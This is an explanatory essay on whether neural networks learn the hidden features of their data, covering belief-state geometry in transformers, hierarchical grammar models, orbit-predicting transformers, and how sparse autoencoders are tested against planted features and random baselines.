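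Some philosophers of science don't count a state as a representation just because a system uses it. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, distinguishes states that affect what a system does from models whose parts stand for parts of the world. A network's inputs and outputs do stand for things in the world, but Duede sees no good evidence that its individual units and weights generally do. Duede compares networks to lattice gas models, which simulate flowing fluids on a two-dimensional grid. These models reproduce large-scale flow well, but it would be a mistake to treat the grid as part of the fluid.

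Kieval argues in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation* that probes and interventions explain the network rather than what it models. They can show that a network uses information about a feature without giving people a representation they can reason with. Kieval thinks a network can provide one if its designers build theoretical knowledge of the subject into its architecture. The Hierarchical Feature Model probably would not qualify, because its structure comes from general principles about ignorance and relevance, not from knowledge of handwriting.

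This objection is strongest when the hidden features are unknown. When researchers already know the features, they can check directly whether a unit tracks slant, and it matters little whether they call the result a representation. With MNIST, they would have to interpret the units first, and they couldn't work out how to do that from a high score on any of these measures. The right standard also depends on their purpose. If they want to learn about handwriting from a model, they need features that people can interpret, even if the model doesn't use them. But to predict or change the model's behaviour, they need evidence that it uses a feature, even if that feature is spread over many units.

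## Networks trained on data from a known process

Researchers who write the program that generates their data know every variable in it, whereas nobody can list the hidden features of handwritten digits. They can train a network on the program's output alone and then check whether the network's activations track the program's variables. Most of this work uses hidden Markov models, which move at random among a few states and emit a symbol at each step. An observer sees only the symbols.

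Different states of the generator can emit the same symbols, so no function of the outputs can recover the current state every time. The outputs determine only the belief state, the probabilities that an ideal observer who knows how the generator works assigns to each possible state. The belief state can therefore be a hidden feature, but the actual state, like the noisy bit behind the three pixels, usually can't.

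### Updating a belief

Write the belief state as a row of probabilities b, one for each state. After seeing the symbol x, the observer replaces b with

b′ ∝ b·T(x)

Here T(x) is a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the generator, starting from state i, emits x and moves to state j. Multiplying by b adds up, for each state, the probabilities of all the ways the generator could have emitted x and reached that state. Dividing by the total makes the new probabilities sum to one.

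Suppose a generator has two states. State A emits 1 with probability 0.8, state B emits 1 with probability 0.2, and otherwise they emit 0. After each symbol the generator switches state with probability 0.1. Then T(1) has the rows (0.72, 0.08) and (0.02, 0.18), and T(0) has the rows (0.18, 0.02) and (0.08, 0.72). An observer who starts at (0.5, 0.5) and sees 1, 1, 0 updates as follows:

| Symbol | b·T(x) | Total | New belief in A and B |
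|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.370, 0.130 | 0.500 | 0.74, 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.538, 0.106 | 0.644 | 0.84, 0.16 |
| 0 | 0.164, 0.135 | 0.299 | 0.55, 0.45 |

The total in each row is the probability the observer had given to the symbol that appeared. The observer's belief depends on the order of the symbols (0, 1, 1 leads to a belief of 0.77 in A), so a network that only counted symbols could not match the observer. The belief in A never rises above 0.87, however many consecutive 1s appear, because the generator may just have switched.

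A belief state consists of projections, one for each state's indicator function. The function that is 1 for A and 0 for B projects to p(A|x), where x is all the symbols so far. Similarly, the function for B projects to p(B|x). If the model is correct, these are the first and second entries of b. A model with the wrong switching probability would give different entries.

### Belief states in transformers

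In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for belief states in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They trained small transformers to predict the next symbol of a hidden Markov model, then examined the residual stream, the vector at each position that every layer reads and adds to. Like the embeddings discussed earlier, this vector can be compared directly with b.

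Their main process, Mess3, has three states and three symbols. At each step it moves to each of the other two states with probability q, and otherwise stays where it is. The resulting state emits its own symbol with probability α and each of the others with probability (1 − α)/2. *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (2026), a scaling study that extends the experiment, uses q = 0.05 and α = 0.85. With these values, the first symbol raises the belief in its own state from 1/3 to 0.85.

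Each belief is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each symbol maps the triangle into a part of itself, so the possible beliefs form a fractal made of smaller and smaller distorted copies of itself. Few other hypotheses about a network would predict such an intricate shape.

Shai and colleagues used linear regression over all possible input sequences and positions to fit b ≈ Wa + c, where a is the 64-dimensional activation vector. In the final layer they found a two-dimensional slice that closely resembled the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. The fit improved gradually during training. It was nearly as good when they fitted the map on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the input sequences, the regression mapped every point to the centre of the triangle.

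Mess3 is a poor test of whether a network represents information about symbols beyond the next one, because its next-symbol probabilities determine the belief. Any network that predicts well must therefore encode the belief in some form, though not necessarily linearly. The second process, RRXOR, is a better test. It emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. An observer who knows that the first random bit comes next and one who knows that the second comes next both give 0 and 1 equal odds, but only the second observer will be able to predict the symbol after that.

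RRXOR has 36 distinct belief states, many of which share the same next-symbol prediction. Shai and colleagues measured the distances between these states in the transformer's representation. Distances between the true beliefs explained 95% of the variation in these distances, while distances between next-symbol predictions explained only 31%. The transformer therefore kept distinctions that its next prediction did not require.

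However, the regression for RRXOR failed on every individual layer, including the last, and succeeded only on the concatenated activations of all layers. The theory allows for this, since the last layer only has to produce the next prediction and can drop everything else. But concatenating the layers also gives the regression several times as many inputs, which may account for part of the improvement.

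A transformer also has less need to store a complete belief in one place, because it can look back at every earlier position, while a recurrent network has only its current state. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) proposes training transformers to predict their next hidden state as well as the next token, to make each hidden state a complete summary of the past.

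Linearity isn't guaranteed either. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer, with weights Rick Goldstein chose by hand, that solves RRXOR perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. It is therefore an empirical finding that training leads to a linear representation, and the experiments did not test whether the transformers use it. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) adds some behavioural evidence. The uncertainty in a small transformer's predictions closely followed that of the exact observer, even on sequences 2.5 times as long as those in training, so the transformer had not simply memorised what to do at each position.

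### How attention approximates the update

In exact updating, each belief is computed from the one before, but a transformer processes all positions in parallel. Its attention heads, which move information between positions, add up vectors from earlier positions using weights that cannot be negative. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out how attention could approximate the update, then checked the answer in trained networks.

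Their approximation adds a separate correction to the starting belief for each earlier symbol. Each correction initially equals the change that symbol would cause if the observer had seen nothing else, and it shrinks as the generator takes more steps. In the two-state example, a 1 raises the belief in A by 0.24, and this correction is multiplied by 0.8 at each later step.

| Symbols seen | Exact belief in A | Sum of separate corrections |
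|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 1, 1 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.86 | 1.09 |

The last value is not a valid probability. The separate corrections overshoot because the second and third 1s mostly repeat the information in the first.

Piotrowski and colleagues found both quantities in one-layer transformers trained on Mess3. After attention, the activations formed a fractal that matched the sum of the separate corrections. The second half of the layer, a small network that processes each position separately, then transformed this fractal into the shape of the exact beliefs. The sum of corrections is a linear function of which symbol stood at which position, so a linear probe could compute it from the raw symbols. The output of the second half is therefore better evidence that the transformer computed something such a probe could not.

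The theory also predicts details of the network. In Mess3, a correction shrinks by a factor of 1 − 3q per step, so at q = 0.15 the attention to a symbol should fall to 55% of its previous value with each step into the past, and it approximately did. When q is above 1/3, the factor is negative, so the corrections must alternate in sign. A single attention head cannot produce this alternation because its attention weights are never negative. Transformers with one head performed worse on such data, and those with two heads learned the predicted solution.

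Such predictions are much less likely to hold by chance than a regression is to score well by chance. But they cover only one family of processes and a single layer. The match with the approximation was close only for α between about 0.2 and 0.6, and Piotrowski and colleagues have no theory of how the second half of the layer works.

### Several processes at once

Real data vary in many ways at once. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) studied how a transformer represents five independent processes that run side by side. Three were Mess3 processes, and two came from a different family that uses four symbols. Each combination of five symbols was a single token, so the transformer's input was only a stream of numbers from 0 to 431.

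A belief about the combined state of all five processes has 3⁵ = 243 entries and varies in 242 dimensions. Because the processes are independent, five separate two-dimensional beliefs contain the same information. During training, the number of dimensions needed for 95% of the variance in the activations fell from about 100 to 11, close to the 10 expected for separate beliefs and far below the 135 expected for a combined belief. Networks large enough to represent the combined belief gave similar results.

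The network also represented each of the five processes in its own subspace, and these subspaces were nearly orthogonal. Their dimensions added up to 14, and together they spanned 12 dimensions; the two numbers would be equal if the subspaces were exactly orthogonal. This is a kind of matching, as described in the previous section, but with subspaces instead of units. However, Shai and colleagues found the subspaces by varying one process while holding the other four fixed, which requires already knowing what the processes are.

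The output layer may explain part of the result. A token's probability is the product of the probabilities of its five symbols, so its log-probability is a sum of five terms. A transformer computes log-probabilities, up to a constant, as a linear function of its last activations. Separate beliefs suit this computation well because each can supply one term of the sum.

A further test replaced some tokens with random ones. An improbable token is then a sign of noise, which weakens the evidence about all five processes together. Beliefs about the processes therefore become correlated, and keeping them separate loses information. At every noise level, the transformers still compressed their activations to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With heavy noise, the activations later expanded again, but with 20% noise they stayed close to the separate form. So the representation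 depends on how the network learns as well as on what would predict the data best. Recurrent networks also tended toward the separate form, though larger ones did so less clearly.

### Tests on language

No one has written down the process that generates English, so the true belief states are unknown. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) addressed this by adding a known hidden variable. Jerpelea had the language model Gemma-2-2B write 400,000 short documents while pushing its activations in one of eight unrelated directions. At each new token, the direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise changed to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a new transformer with 110 million parameters on the text alone.

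An ideal observer given Gemma's token probabilities could identify the current direction 76% of the time. A linear map from the new transformer's activations identified it 58% of the time, against 12.5% for guessing. The map predicted the observer's full belief with an R² of 0.49, but another transformer, trained on text in which the direction could jump anywhere, reached 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the fit therefore came from recognising the eight directions, and only a little from learning how one followed another.

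The activations also reflected the order of the directions on the ring. Jerpelea averaged the activations for each direction, using only tokens before the first switch so that nothing could carry over from a neighbouring direction. Of the 2,520 ways to arrange eight points on a ring, the true order fitted these averages best. In the two control transformers, the true order did not fit unusually well.

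In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched for belief states in the larger Gemma-2-9B without first planting any. Levinson grouped features from a sparse autoencoder and looked for groups whose activity filled a triangle or a similar shape with more corners. If such a shape represents a belief, a point's position in it should predict the next token better than any single feature does. Five of 13 candidate groups passed this test either near the corners or in the interior, and none of three random groups did.

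In only one of the five groups, steering also seemed to work. Its corners resembled first, second and third person, and pushing the activations towards a corner changed the text as expected, scoring 0.42 compared with up to 0.36 for random groups. But this group failed in the interior, where a real mixture of possibilities should matter most. Levinson calls the findings preliminary, which seems right.

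Another approach is to put the output of a known process in a language model's prompt, as *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) did with three-state hidden Markov models. A linear probe could recover the true belief from the activations, and replacing the part of the activations that the probe used changed the model's predictions accordingly. The 2024 experiments lacked this evidence that the model uses the belief. But when states changed slowly and the symbols were noisy, the model's predictions soon converged on those of a linear method based on short runs of recent symbols. Recovering the belief from the activations therefore does not prove that the model carries out the exact update. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found that beliefs about the mean and spread of a distribution lie on curved surfaces in a language model's activations, so moving in a straight line can change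 more than the intended quantity.

### Features a task does not need

A classifier needs to keep only the information that helps it predict the label. In *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) used the Random Hierarchy Model, an artificial grammar, to study what happens to the rest. A class label can turn into any of m pairs of high-level features, which they call synonyms. Each of these features can turn into any of m pairs of lower-level features, and so on for L levels. Each pair has only one possible source, so the bottom row always determines the label. The network is given only the bottom row and the label.

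One setting has three levels, eight labels, eight features at each level and eight synonyms for each label or feature. Each input is a row of eight symbols, so there are about 16.8 million possible inputs. Deep networks learn to classify them from roughly n·mᴸ examples, where n is the number of labels, m the number of synonyms and L the number of levels. That is about 4,100 examples in this setting. Networks with one hidden layer need a sizeable fraction of all possible inputs.

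Cagnetta and colleagues swapped pairs for their synonyms and measured how much the activations in each layer of the deep networks changed, relative to the difference between two random inputs. A value of 0 means the swap doesn't change the layer's activations. Layers from the second on became insensitive to swaps at the lowest level, layers from the third on became insensitive to swaps one level up, and so on. This happened at the same amount of training data at which classification errors dropped.

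An input in this setting is fully described by its label and seven choices among synonyms. Each of these eight variables takes 3 bits, for a total of 24. A network that classifies perfectly needs to retain only the label's 3 bits and can lose the 21 that specify the synonym choices. Those choices are still real variables in the data, and a model trained to generate the inputs would have to reproduce them.

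The hierarchy also matters only because of the labels. With these numbers, every row of eight symbols is equally likely, so a generative model trained on the rows alone would have no structure to recover. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether a network has recovered the hidden features of such data without saying what it is meant to predict.

Even with labels, networks can fail to recover the hidden features. They find synonyms because synonymous pairs are as common as each other within each class, while other pairs usually are not. Cagnetta and colleagues built a version in which every pair is equally common in every class. The hierarchy still determined the label, but deep networks did little better than guessing. In most settings, this held even after training on more than 90% of all inputs.

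In *Emergence and Function of Abstract Representations in Self-Supervised Transformers*, Ferry, Ching and Kawai (2023) trained small transformers to restore hidden squares on boards that contained known objects. Partway through the network, the representations of squares with the same meaning became similar, although the network still had to tell the squares apart to restore them. When the researchers altered these shared representations, the restored boards changed.

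The Random Hierarchy Model is far simpler than language or images. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) proves that a network trained one layer at a time can learn the model by giving synonyms nearly the same representation. But *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) points out that real data contain ambiguities that only context can resolve, and that nobody has a full theory of how ordinary training builds such a hierarchy.

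### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts planetary orbits had learned Newtonian mechanics. They simulated 10 million solar systems and recorded each as a sequence of positions, 20 billion tokens in all. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999.

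Their inductive bias probe tests how the network generalises when it learns a new task from little data, rather than reading its activations. They made up 100 functions of the Newtonian state (the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities) and trained the network further on a few examples of each. If the network had organised orbits by their state, it should have given similar answers for similar states. Instead, it often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

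They also trained it to predict gravitational force, which is proportional to m₁m₂/r² for masses m₁ and m₂ at distance r. They then used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law implied by its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different laws, none of which made physical sense. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19·m₁)). The same method found the correct law for a predictor that received the true state as input.

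That comparison is not quite fair to the transformer. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but that mass hardly affects the orbit and could be inferred only from a slight movement of the sun. Jupiter shifts our Sun by about 0.005 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and the transformer received positions rounded to steps of about 0.014 times that distance. So even an ideal observer of the orbits would often misjudge the force. But such an observer would still find that the force falls with the square of the distance, and the transformer's answers did not follow that rule.

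Similar failures appeared in simpler worlds. In one, an agent moved left, moved right or stayed on a line with up to five positions. With five positions, every network's top prediction was legal 100% of the time. But on new tasks the networks often treated two sequences differently even when both ended in the same position, and the transformer did worse than the recurrent networks. In the board game Othello, about 90% or more of the top predictions were legal. Yet a transformer trained on 20 million games treated identical boards no more consistently than an untrained one (0.70 against 0.71, where 1 is perfect).

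Vafa and colleagues think the networks group together situations that allow the same next moves. When they trained an Othello network to draw the board, it often drew boards with pieces wrong but exactly the same legal moves as the real board.

### What prediction requires

One reply to these failures is that a predictor does not need the generator's own variables. Shalizi and Crutchfield's *Computational Mechanics* places two histories in the same causal state if both histories give the same probabilities for everything that can follow. The paper proves that the causal state is the smallest summary of the past that predicts as well as the whole past does, or in statistical terms, a minimal sufficient statistic for the future.

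This summary can leave out a variable of the generator even when an observer could work it out. Suppose the two-state generator also recorded whether it had emitted an even or odd number of 1s, but never used the record. It would then have four states, and an observer who had watched from the start would know the record exactly. But the outputs would be no different, so tracking the record would not help a network predict them.

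Infinitely many hidden Markov models can produce the same outputs, so Shai and colleagues (2024) expect a network to represent beliefs about the hidden state of the smallest one. Even the smallest model may not resemble the process that generated the data. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) describes ordinary random processes whose most compact description uses the mathematics of quantum states, or of something more general. The activations of networks trained on these processes were arranged according to that compact description, even though no quantum system had produced the data.

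The same reply applies to orbits, because an orbit has more than one good set of coordinates. Newton's approach describes a planet by its position and velocity, while Kepler's uses the ellipse and the planet's place on it. If the sun's mass is known, one can compute either set from the other, so both count equally as hidden features of the orbit.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found that the design of the transformer determines which set it favours. They first traced part of the earlier failure to how Vafa and colleagues had encoded positions, with each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens and no indication of which tokens stood for neighbouring places. A linear probe on the trained token representations recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86. Liu and colleagues therefore gave their transformers the coordinates as plain numbers and added noise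 during training to keep small errors from building up.

| Positions the transformer can see | R² for the ellipse | R² for the force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

The transformer with Kepler's coordinates predicted more accurately, probably because an ellipse fitted to 100 points is less sensitive to noise. Selecting for accuracy alone would therefore not have favoured Newton's coordinates. Restricting the transformer to two positions did favour them, but Liu and colleagues chose that restriction because they already knew that Newton's law needs only two.

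The high R² for the strength of the force is better evidence than the result for its direction. The force on a planet is roughly proportional to its next position minus twice its current position plus its previous one, so a linear probe can compute the direction from the two input positions and the predicted one. It can't compute the strength this way, because strength isn't a linear function of positions. The data also covered only single planets orbiting identical suns, and a probe doesn't show whether the transformer would apply the force to a new task, which is what Vafa and colleagues had tested.

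The reply works less well for Othello. Two boards with the same legal moves now will usually have different legal moves later, so they belong to different causal states, and an ideal predictor has to distinguish them. Earlier studies by Kenneth Li, Neel Nanda and others found the board in the activations of Othello networks, so the networks may retain the board without relying on it when they learn something new.

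## Sparse autoencoders tested against known features

Duranthon and colleagues did not need to choose a function φ because they only wanted to know how much information a hidden layer holds. Researchers who interpret large language models also want to know what the information is about, so they need an explicit φ. A probe provides φ only for a feature that someone has already thought of. Single neurons are poor choices for φ because many respond to several unrelated concepts.

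A popular explanation for these mixed neurons, the superposition hypothesis, is that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. In this view, each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, and the directions overlap slightly. There are then too few coordinates for any rotation to give every feature its own. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for these directions without labels by learning to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few of them.

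### How a sparse autoencoder works

Given an activation vector x, the encoder computes a longer list of numbers,

z = f(W_enc·x + b_enc)

and the decoder uses the list to reconstruct x:

x̂ = b_dec + Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ

Each entry zⱼ is the activity of one latent, and dⱼ is that latent's direction, usually with a length of 1. The function f sets negative values to zero, so most latents are silent on most inputs. Training minimises the average of

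‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ

over many activations. The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second penalises activity. A larger λ makes the latents sparser but the reconstruction worse. TopK SAEs drop the second term and instead keep only the k most active latents for each input. BatchTopK SAEs apply the same limit on average over a batch of inputs, and JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each latent.

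A latent's activity is a candidate for one component of φ. It is a weighted sum followed by a threshold, so it cannot act as a lookup table. But an SAE may have tens of thousands of latents, so for almost any concept, some latents will correlate with it by chance.

Sparse autoencoders are built on the assumption that features are directions, that the network adds them together, and that few are active at once. Suppose three features share two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart. If only one is active at a time, three latents pointing in these directions can recover each feature, because the other two latents get negative inputs and output zero. But if two features are active together, each with a strength of 1, their sum is a vector of length 1 halfway between them. The encoder then gives each of their latents an activity of 0.5 instead of 1, so the reconstruction is half as long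 as it should be.

### Why a sparser dictionary can be wrong

An SAE can also fail when it reconstructs everything perfectly. Suppose a language model has an "animal" direction a and a "dog" direction d, perpendicular to each other and both of length 1. Text about a dog produces the activation a + d, and text about any other animal produces a. Two dictionaries can reconstruct these activations without error:

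| Latent directions | Activity on a dog | Penalty on a dog | Penalty on another animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and d | "animal" 1, "dog" 1 | 2 | 1 |
| a and (a + d)/√2 | "animal" 0, "dog" 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 |

The second dictionary has the lower loss. If one animal in five is a dog, the average penalty falls from 1.2 to 1.08. A simple encoder can do this by giving the "animal" latent the input weights a − d, which yield 1 for other animals and 0 for dogs. Someone who looked at examples that activate this latent would probably call it an animal detector, even though it misses every dog.

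This failure is known as absorption. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that when a specific feature implies a more general one, the reconstruction can stay perfect at any degree of absorption, while the sparsity penalty falls as absorption increases. The wrong dictionary therefore has the lower loss, so more data or better optimisation would not solve the problem.

Unrelated features can merge in a similar way. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents needs two to describe a blue square. One with nine latents can have a separate latent for each combination, so it needs only one. Enlarging the dictionary can therefore replace the six true features with combinations of them.

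### Planted features

To see how often SAEs fail in practice, researchers create artificial activations from directions they have chosen. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. Each activation was a sum of about 20 of them, with random strengths. The SAEs had ideal settings, with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time.

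When all the features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance in the activations. In a Matryoshka SAE, the first part of the dictionary must also reconstruct the input by itself. With BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent's direction.

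In a more realistic version, feature frequencies ranged from about 1 in 16 activations to 1 in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%. The designs mostly found the most common features. This partly explains the good reconstruction, since the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all activity under this distribution, so ignoring the rare ones adds little reconstruction error.

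That does not explain the good reconstruction when all features were equally common. A rough calculation suggests that a large dictionary can reconstruct well even with the wrong directions. For any vector in 100 dimensions, the best of 3,200 random directions typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with it, and so accounts for about 12% of its squared length. If each further direction accounts for 12% of what is left, 20 directions together account for about 92%, even if none is close to a true feature. An SAE's encoder can't choose directions this carefully, but training can give it better directions than random ones. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK did better because its strict limit on every input allows fewer such alternatives.

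They argue that a more realistic test would only be harder, because the features of real networks are correlated. But their test is harder than one on a real network would be in at least one way. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions. Among 73,728 random directions in that space, the closest to a given vector typically has a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.09, and features that overlap so little should be easier to tell apart.

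In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. About two thirds of the features form trees, in which a feature can be active only if its parent is. For example, a "dog" feature could be active only if its parent "animal" feature was. Many features are also correlated, and about 34 features are active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave the SAEs only 4,096 latents because they assume that real SAEs always have fewer latents than the model has features.

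They treated each latent as a detector for the feature it matched best and scored it by F1, which is high only if the detector catches most occurrences of the feature and raises few false alarms. Matryoshka SAEs did best, with an F1 of about 0.88. Supervised linear probes reached 0.974, so the information was available in the activations. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time to account for what the previous ones left unexplained, had the best reconstruction but recovered the features poorly. As the features overlapped more, these SAEs got better at reconstruction and worse at recovery, as one would expect if they were exploiting the overlaps, as in the calculation with random directions.

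Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the SAEs are at fault, because the test's features are directions by construction. That seems right, but it is less clear which design is best. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on the same benchmark, Matryoshka had the worst recovery. The two teams used different training settings and scores, so a ranking from either team may not hold elsewhere.

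*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) used the benchmark to check the scores researchers rely on when they don't know the true features. Across 35 trained SAEs, the average cosine similarity between latents and their matched features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Yet for almost every SAE, a probe using 16 latents could detect a single feature with more than 99% accuracy, so features could be read from the latents without having latents of their own. On another common score, which measures whether removing some latents corrects a biased probe, a perfect SAE made from the true directions ranked below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

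### Agreement between training runs

If SAEs found the true features of a language model, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. They paired the latents of the two SAEs to maximize total similarity. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder weights and decoder direction each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner.

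SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on one layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their latents across training runs. The figure was only 30% for SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on the larger Llama 3 8B. Adding more runs increased the proportion of latents with a match, but slowly. With nine SAEs for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in any one of them still had no counterpart in the other eight.

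Some of the unshared latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model could predict its activity well from that description. The shared latents were easier to interpret on average, but a single training run evidently misses many interpretable features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than a complete list of the features a model uses.

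More recent work suggests that the disagreement matters less than these percentages imply. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) that latents recurring across seeds carry most of the signal needed for reconstruction and prediction. Unstable latents have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text. Although their directions differ between runs, together they span similar subspaces. In an artificial example, SAEs with different seeds recovered the subspace of a planted feature but divided it into different latents.

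Two SAEs could easily learn different latents for the same feature if that feature needs more than one dimension. For example, Leask and colleagues cite evidence that GPT-2's activations for the days of the week form a circle. An SAE has to cover a circle with several separate directions, and the data doesn't determine where to put them.

### Larger and smaller dictionaries

The features an SAE finds also depend on the size of its dictionary. Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and inserted latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some made the reconstruction worse because they repeated information the smaller SAE already had. Others improved it because they added information the smaller SAE had missed. For example, the SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", and no latent in the SAE with 768 resembled it.

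Larger dictionaries are more complete, but their latents may not be basic units. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, with 2,304 latents, on the 49,152 directions of a larger one. The second SAE broke the larger one's "Einstein" direction into components, including ones for scientists, famous people, Germany and words that begin with a capital E. Given only descriptions of such components, GPT-4o-mini picked the original latent out of five options 73% of the time. The components also resembled the latents of small SAEs trained directly on GPT-2.

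This is good evidence that many latents are mixtures, but weaker evidence that the model has no separate feature for Einstein. The second SAE accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions. Absorption would also produce the same result. In the dog example, the absorbed latent's direction is an equal mixture of "animal" and "dog", even though the model has a separate direction for dogs.

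### Random directions and random networks

A trained SAE should clearly outperform one that could not learn its features. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2-2B with three restricted kinds of SAE. One had fixed random directions, drawn to have the same covariance as real activations, and could train only its encoder. Another had fixed random encoder weights. In the third, the directions could move, but only while their cosine similarity with their random starting points stayed at 0.8 or above. The results for BatchTopK SAEs with about 160 active latents were:

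| SAE | Variance explained | Probe on one latent | Probe on five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The probes were scored on how well they recognised concepts such as a person's profession or the language of a text, and guessing would score 0.5. The editing test replaced some of a word's latents with those of another word. A successful edit might make the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the city's language. Latents from the SAE with nearly fixed directions were also about as easy to describe in words as those from the fully trained one (0.88 against 0.90).

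No single restricted SAE matched the trained ones on every test, so the paper's description of them as matching is too strong. Across several layers and models, fully trained SAEs were significantly better at reconstruction in all 30 comparisons, at probing in 21 and at editing in 20.

The SAE with nearly fixed directions is also less random than "nearly fixed" suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of up to 0.6 to a feature perpendicular to that point. This is far more than chance would produce in 2,304 dimensions, so these latents may have learned a good deal. The fixed random directions are a cleaner control, and their scores support the more modest conclusion that an SAE can do fairly well on the usual tests without having found the right directions.

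Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers with the same mean and variance, then trained SAEs on the activations. Another language model wrote a description of each latent and used it to judge which words would activate that latent. In the larger models, the scores for these judgements were similar whether the weights were trained or random. The scores fell almost to chance only in a control in which the model received a new random vector every time a word appeared.

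Judging by the control, the likely reason is that even in a random network, the word "dog" always enters as the same vector, and the layers pass on some trace of it. If an input is a sum of feature directions, x = Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ, then multiplying it by any weight matrix W gives Wx = Σⱼ zⱼ(Wdⱼ). The directions change, but the same features are active with the same strengths. Heap and colleagues found in small simulations that non-linear random networks may also preserve such structure, or even strengthen it.

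The latents in random and trained networks differed in a way the scores did not measure. Those in random networks mostly responded to one or a few specific words, while those in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range of words, which suggests that they were more abstract. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that a high average score cannot show that SAEs learn something from a network's training, not that they learn nothing from it. They also cite a study of chess in which SAEs found much more structure in trained networks than in random ones. Useful concepts in chess may be more common, and less closely tied to single inputs, than words are in text.

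### Data, activations or computation

A feature found by an SAE may belong to the data, to the activations or to the model's computation.

A feature belongs to the data if it describes the inputs, regardless of what the model does with them. An SAE can find a feature of this kind, such as the word "dog", even in a network with random weights. A feature belongs to the activations if the model's vectors vary along a direction that corresponds to it. A trained model might have a direction shared by "dog", "puppy" and "terrier" that a random one lacks. A feature belongs to the computation if later layers use it, for example to predict the word "barked". One feature can belong to all three, but each claim needs its own evidence.

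The hidden features φ*(x) belong to the data by definition, so an SAE that finds words in a random network has recovered real features. But this is no evidence that training led the model to represent those features, which is what the 2019 claim is about. Comparing the trained model with a random network can help settle that question. Agreement between seeds is evidence that a direction or subspace is a stable property of the activations, though an SAE's training method could also produce the same error every time.

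*Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends three checks on whether the computation uses a feature, all of which intervene on the feature's latent. Removing the latent should remove the concept from the model's responses, activating the latent alone should produce the concept, and neither change should affect anything else. The absorbed "dog" latent would fail the last check. It contributes all of a + d to an activation about a dog, so removing it would also remove the information that the dog is an animal. Interventions also need random baselines, since SAEs with random directions scored 0.55 on the editing test.

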